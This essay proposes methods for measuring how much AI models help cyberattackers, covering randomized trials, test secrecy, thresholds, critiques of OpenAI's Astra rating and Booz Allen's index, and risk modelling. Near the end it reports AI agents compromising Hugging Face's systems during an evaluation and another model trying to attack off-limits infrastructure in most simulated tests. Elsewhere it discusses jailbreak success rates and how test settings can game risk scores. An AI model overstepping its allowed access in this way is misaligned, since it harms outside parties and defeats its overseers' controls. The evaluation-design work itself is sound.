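Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. His targets range from national governments to small companies. A test environment that starts the attacker inside the network suits an insider, who already has a login, but it skips the step of getting in, which a thrill seeker may find hard. An undefended environment is fairly realistic for a small company that can't afford a security team, but not for a large bank. No trial can cover every pairing of attacker and target, so evaluators should choose one or two and limit their conclusions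 to those.

Evaluators need to state the budget because real attackers' spending doesn't suggest an obvious figure. Lohn cites cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of about a million. Participants with and without AI should get the same hours and money. Those with AI would pay for their tokens out of that money, and the others could buy ordinary tools. If evaluators also record when each attempt succeeded, they can report success rates at several budgets from one trial, which is useful because success can depend heavily on the token limit, as it did on Zero Energy.

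### Comparison groups

If people with AI compete against people with only a search engine, AI gets credit for work that ordinary software could have done. A full trial therefore needs four groups.

| Group | What participants have | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Search, manuals and basic tools | The starting point |
| Automated tools | The same, plus conventional software that runs known attacks | The effect of ordinary automation |
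| Chatbot | All of the above, plus a model that gives advice | The effect of advice |
| Agent | All of the above, with the same model able to run commands | The effect of handing over the work |

For most decisions, the important comparison is between the agent group and the automated-tools group, because real attackers already have those tools. The chatbot group helps explain the result. RAND's follow-up changed several things at once, so it couldn't isolate the cause of its result. Evaluators should also run the agent alone, which needs no extra participants.

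Evaluators should repeat the comparison between attackers with and without AI, because what attackers can do without it changes over time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports an example from Anthropic involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners find it too.

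A computer should assign participants to groups at random within each level of skill. Otherwise the groups could differ from the start, as they may have in Hack The Box's contest. Participants can also distort the comparison by helping one another, since a tip from someone with AI raises the score of someone without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends assigning participants together when they are likely to interact. It also recommends using one version of the model throughout the study and checking whether participants follow the rules on AI use.

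### A secret network with someone defending it

Vendors can prepare for MITRE's tests because they know the adversary in advance, and AI models can have a similar advantage if the answers were in their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI concluded that the score might be inflated and built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

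Evaluators should likewise keep the network secret and build several variants of it, so they can retire one after publishing its details. Secrecy is harder when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can see the scenario in its own records. The evaluators would need the developer to agree not to study those records or train on them.

The network also needs harmless activity, such as simulated staff who log in, move files and occasionally set off an alarm. Without it, a defender could treat every unusual event as the attack, much as some products did in MITRE's early rounds.

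Half the participants should face an active defender. The defender could be an AI agent whose version never changes, or a human team that follows written rules and doesn't know which attackers have AI. It must keep the company's services running, so it can't win by disconnecting everything. A small pilot can show whether the network is too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between participants with and without AI.

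### One main score, chosen beforehand

Vendors in the same MITRE round claimed 100% by choosing what to count after seeing the results. Uplift evaluators should register one main score before the trial, such as whether a participant reaches the goal within eight hours. They can use time, money and partial progress to explain the result, but not to replace a disappointing one. They should count every attempt that starts, unless it meets an exclusion rule they wrote down beforehand.

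MITRE also lets vendors change their products and retest. The equivalent for AI is improving the agent's prompts and tools after watching it fail. Retesting is useful because determined attackers do it too, but evaluators should publish the results from before and after the changes separately.

*Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes between describing a study's methods, sharing its data, having an outsider verify the work, and repeating the analysis or the trial. Sharing the data lets others check whether another reasonable analysis changes the answer. In the social and behavioural sciences, according to research it cites, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. In an uplift test, the command logs matter as much as the final scores because they show whether the agent solved the problem, looked up the answer or started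 from another attacker's progress.

### An invented trial of 200 novices

Testing all four groups on both a passive and a defended network, with 50 people for each combination of group and network, would take 400 participants. Suppose the evaluators have the budget for only 200. They keep the automated-tools group and the agent group, randomly assign 50 novices to each of the four remaining combinations, and give everyone one eight-hour attempt.

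| Network | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 points | 34 to 66 |
| Defended | 2 of 50 (4%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 10 points | −1 to 21 |

The standard error for the defended network is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 50 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The interval includes zero, so chance could explain the whole gain on the defended network. It also includes 20 points, which would be a serious increase. An exact test, which is better for counts this small, gives a p-value of about 0.16.

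The trial is more informative about the defence. The two uplift estimates differ by 40 points, with an interval from about 21 to 59, so the defender clearly reduced the number of extra successes that AI produced. Reporting only the result from the passive network would be accurate for that network but badly misleading about companies that respond to attacks.

Combining the two estimates requires data from outside the trial on how common each kind of target is. If 30% of the organisations that novices attack are passive and 70% respond, the average uplift is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 points. If the proportions are reversed, it is 38 points.

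The evaluators could have learned more from the same 200 people by assigning most of them to the defended network. With 20 people in each passive cell, 80 in each defended cell and the same success rates, the interval for the passive network would widen to 25 to 75 points, which still shows a large effect. The interval for the defended network would narrow to about 1 to 19 points and no longer include zero. Even so, the trial would need about 125 people in each defended cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points on that network. The stricter significance threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines* would raise that to about 212.

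*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for keeping a conclusion within the limits of its evidence. For the original trial, the conclusion would read roughly: "Among novices attacking this defended network for eight hours, access to this agent changed the success rate by an estimated 10 points (−1 to 21) compared with ordinary automated tools. Conclusions about other networks or agents require further evidence."

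### Who benefits from a high or low score?

Security vendors nearly always want a high score, but AI developers' interests are less consistent, because a low risk score makes a model easier to release and a high one can help advertise it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a critical cyber risk in September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company also promoted the model as state of the art in cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI launched an Astra model for vulnerability research, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). These incentives don't prove that anyone distorted a test, but they are a reason to have someone else choose the test settings.

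Those settings can change a result considerably. A developer could lower a model's score by using simple prompts, a small token budget and a well-defended network, and leaving the safeguards on, or raise it by doing the opposite. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large US developers, acknowledges that elicitation methods are not standardised and that this makes developers' results hard to compare.

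Evaluators should test a model both with its safeguards, as the public would use it, and without them, as an attacker who had defeated them would. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters, so this isn't an estimate of Astra's overall security. But an uplift trial that stopped at the first refusal would miss any help an attacker could get by rephrasing the request.

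Some developers also judge their own results. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon used benchmarks, expert testers and uplift studies to decide whether the company's Nova Premier model exceeded its release thresholds. Under Amazon's policy, senior leaders review such findings before deciding whether to release a model. These leaders have information that outsiders lack, but they also have a product to launch. An independent evaluator who could publish the findings would make the result more credible.

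### How much uplift is "material"?

Even a perfect trial can't show that a model has crossed an undefined threshold. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Developer | Part of its threshold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new, high-value flaws | How much is material |
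| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | How much is significant |
| Google DeepMind | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | The size of both the uplift and the harm |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill | How much is meaningful |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a company network with best-practice protection | Which protections count |

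The Forum represents the companies that wrote such words, yet it concedes that they are ambiguous and leave the decision to each developer's judgement. The Forum also leaves open whether developers should worry more about small gains for many novices or a large gain for one capable group. Meta says that its weaponization thresholds depend on how much uplift a model provides towards a threat scenario, but someone still has to decide how much is too much.

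Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they assessed had stated a tolerable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

Suppose a developer set a limit of 15 points of uplift for novices. In the invented trial, the whole interval for the passive network lies above 15, so the model has crossed the limit there. On the defended network, the estimate of 10 is below the limit, but the interval extends to 21. Whether the developer may release the model then depends on whether it must show that uplift is below the limit or others must show that uplift is above it.

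For dangerous capabilities, it is better to require the developer to show that the whole interval around the uplift estimate lies below 15 points than to require evaluators to prove that uplift exceeds 15. If evaluators have to prove it, a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a small, imprecise trial. Putting the burden on the developer rewards it for collecting more evidence. With an estimate of 10 points, it would need about 245 people in each defended cell. This requirement could delay a harmless model, so regulators might reserve it for models that have already done well on cheaper tests.

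### OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra

OpenAI has a clearer threshold than many of its competitors, but its rating of Astra still depended heavily on how it tested the model. Both conditions for OpenAI's Critical level concern attacks on hardened targets, and one requires success against many systems. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it, and two days later it released the model with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

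OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised the model without offering ideas, and it could use up to 64 subagents, additional copies working on parts of the task. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. The browser test would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit with no second attempt.

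Irregular worked with OpenAI and needs developers' cooperation for this kind of testing. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts described both of their targets as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies don't agree on what good protection includes, so the two findings may not conflict. Still, an outsider can't easily tell how many systems count as "many" or how much protection counts as "hardened".

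The rating was probably right, and later results from Zero Energy supported it. Those results came from AISI, a government body with no model to sell. OpenAI had an interest in advertising Astra's abilities, but it also had reasons to avoid the rating, which required stronger safeguards and contributed to delays. Waiting for a human trial before adding those safeguards would have been reckless.

However, the rating doesn't measure uplift. OpenAI says it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time and money that attackers need, but its published cyber tests mostly compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't measure how long a human team would take to break into the same browser with and without Astra. Some of the results also come from a version available through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, not the default product. The same model could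 therefore give quite different uplift to an approved security researcher and an ordinary user.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, has a more consistent commercial interest in high threat scores. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 AI models and urges the United States to invest in AI for cyber attack and defence, which is work the company sells. The report also says the company's defensive methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95%, but does not give the number of attempts behind that figure.

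The Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, and the other measures how far it gets through an attack on a company network, with and without stolen login details. Booz Allen checked progress against the network's own logs, which is better than trusting the model's account. Booz Allen says it repeated each test but doesn't say how many times.

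Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, well ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49. Lower down, the ranking depends on weighting the two scores equally. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both and came fifth. GLM-5.2 scored 27 for finding flaws and 47 for the network attack, so it ranked lower even though it reached the final objective and Kimi K3 did not. If the network attack counted for three quarters of the index, Kimi K3 would fall to eighth. Booz Allen's headline is also selective, because it says only one model can carry out the full attack, while its table credits four with reaching the objective. An average score hides the differences in reliability among those four.

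The largest problem is elicitation. Booz Allen gave the models no extra tools or supporting software in the ranked tests, to isolate the models' own ability. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 under these conditions, but the company reports that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos when given an attack harness, software that supplies tools, memory and feedback. Real attackers can build or download one, so the index could rank a dangerous model near the bottom. Refusals could also lower a model's score. One OpenAI model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

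Booz Allen acknowledges both effects and sensibly recommends testing complete systems, but a policymaker who reads only the ranking will miss that advice. Like the Astra rating, the index lacks a comparison with people working without AI, so it can't support a claim about uplift.

### From a test result to a risk estimate

A success rate becomes more useful when combined with the number of attackers and the damage they cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the AI safety organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, estimates risk in this way:

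annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Imagined at a larger scale, 1,000 novices might each attack two defended organisations a year and cause $50,000 of damage per break-in. At the invented trial's success rates of 4% without AI and 14% with it, AI would raise annual break-ins from 80 to 280 and annual harm from $4 million to $14 million. The interval of −1 to 21 points for the rise in success rate means that the change in annual harm could be anywhere from a $1 million reduction to a $21 million increase.

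AI could also double both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, which would raise harm to $56 million. Of the $52 million increase, only $10 million would come from the higher success rate at the original number of attempts. A trial that recruits its attackers and gives each of them one attempt can't measure the other $42 million.

SaferAI built nine such models for different kinds of attack. It divided each attack into steps using ATT&CK and used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. It then estimated how each part of the formula would change as AI models improved on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. SaferAI also had language models imitate experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

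Since every estimate is uncertain, SaferAI combined them using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a plausible value for each part of the formula, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible harm instead of one falsely precise figure.

In the models, current AI appeared to increase risk in seven of the nine scenarios, through both more attacks and more successful ones. Neither novices nor experts consistently benefited more from AI in the models. SaferAI is right to advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, because the link between a benchmark score and real damage is based on judgement.

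A randomised trial could replace part of that judgement with a measured success rate, but much of the uncertainty about total harm would remain. The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities, and the imitation experts often gave much lower figures for those three quantities than the human experts did.

### Checking the estimate against incidents

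Records of real attacks could help with the missing quantities and can show whether a test resembles what attackers do. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises industry reports from August 2026 in which phishing, stolen passwords and exposed services remained central. In one set of findings, 75% of completed investigations involved problems with identity or access privileges. An uplift trial based only on exotic software flaws would therefore miss much of what attackers do.

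THE Journal also reports breakout times below 30 minutes. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. If participants with AI take five hours to do this in a trial, evaluators should find out why. The participants may be less skilled than real criminals, or the network may be unusually hard. The industry figure alone doesn't prove that AI made attackers faster, since skilled intruders could already move quickly.

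A stronger check would start with a prediction. In the invented trial, AI multiplied successes by 6 on the passive network and by 3.5 on the defended one. If AI makes novices attack both kinds of organisation more often by the same proportion, the factor by which break-ins increase should be about 1.7 times as large at organisations that don't respond to alerts as at those that do. Comparing the two kinds of organisation would remove some of the effect of a general rise in crime. The prediction is rough, however, because one cell of the trial had only two successes, so a mismatch would be weak evidence against it.

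Investigators would have to record how far each attack got, when defenders responded and whether the attacker used AI, which they often won't know. They also see few failed attacks and miss undetected intrusions, and many of the companies that publish incident data sell security products. Insurers and governments could reduce these problems by collecting the same details from every victim, including those that stopped the attack early.

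### Cost, secrecy and safety

One objection is that such a test would be expensive and slow. Paying 200 novices $50 an hour for eight hours each would cost $80,000, before the evaluators build a network or pay any defenders. Developers may also have released better models by the time the evaluators publish their results.

Evaluators can save money by testing each new model with agents alone and repeating the human trial only when the agents' results change substantially. Even a long agent run on Zero Energy cost only a few hundred dollars. Evaluators could also reuse some results from people without AI, as long as the network stayed secret and ordinary tools had not improved much. Each new trial should still include a small group without AI, because this year's novices may differ from last year's. The trial would still be expensive, but a developer that spends heavily on training a model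 can afford to help pay for it. The developer should not control the result.

Publishing logs might teach attackers new methods or reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into for this reason. But Lauscher, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Neues ChatGPT-Modell vorgestellt*, a collection of expert reactions to Astra, found the model hard to judge because OpenAI had not published the details. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores, exclusions and analysis immediately, give an independent reviewer the full logs, and release edited logs once the flaws have been fixed and the network retired.

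The safety objection is more serious because AI agents have already compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. In later simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack off-limits infrastructure in 56% of tests. Astra never did, but evaluators can't rely on the next model to behave the same way.

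An uplift trial should run on a network whose only outside connection is a controlled link to the AI model, and someone should be able to stop an agent immediately. ExploitGym's updated version stays offline throughout each run. Isolation makes the test less realistic because real attackers can search the web, but evaluators can give every group stored copies of public manuals.

A trial with safeguards off would also create a risk by giving novices practice with an unusually capable attack tool. Evaluators should screen participants, supervise the sessions and keep the model and its output on the test computers. If they can't run the trial safely with a particular model, they should test the agent without human participants and report the result as autonomous capability.
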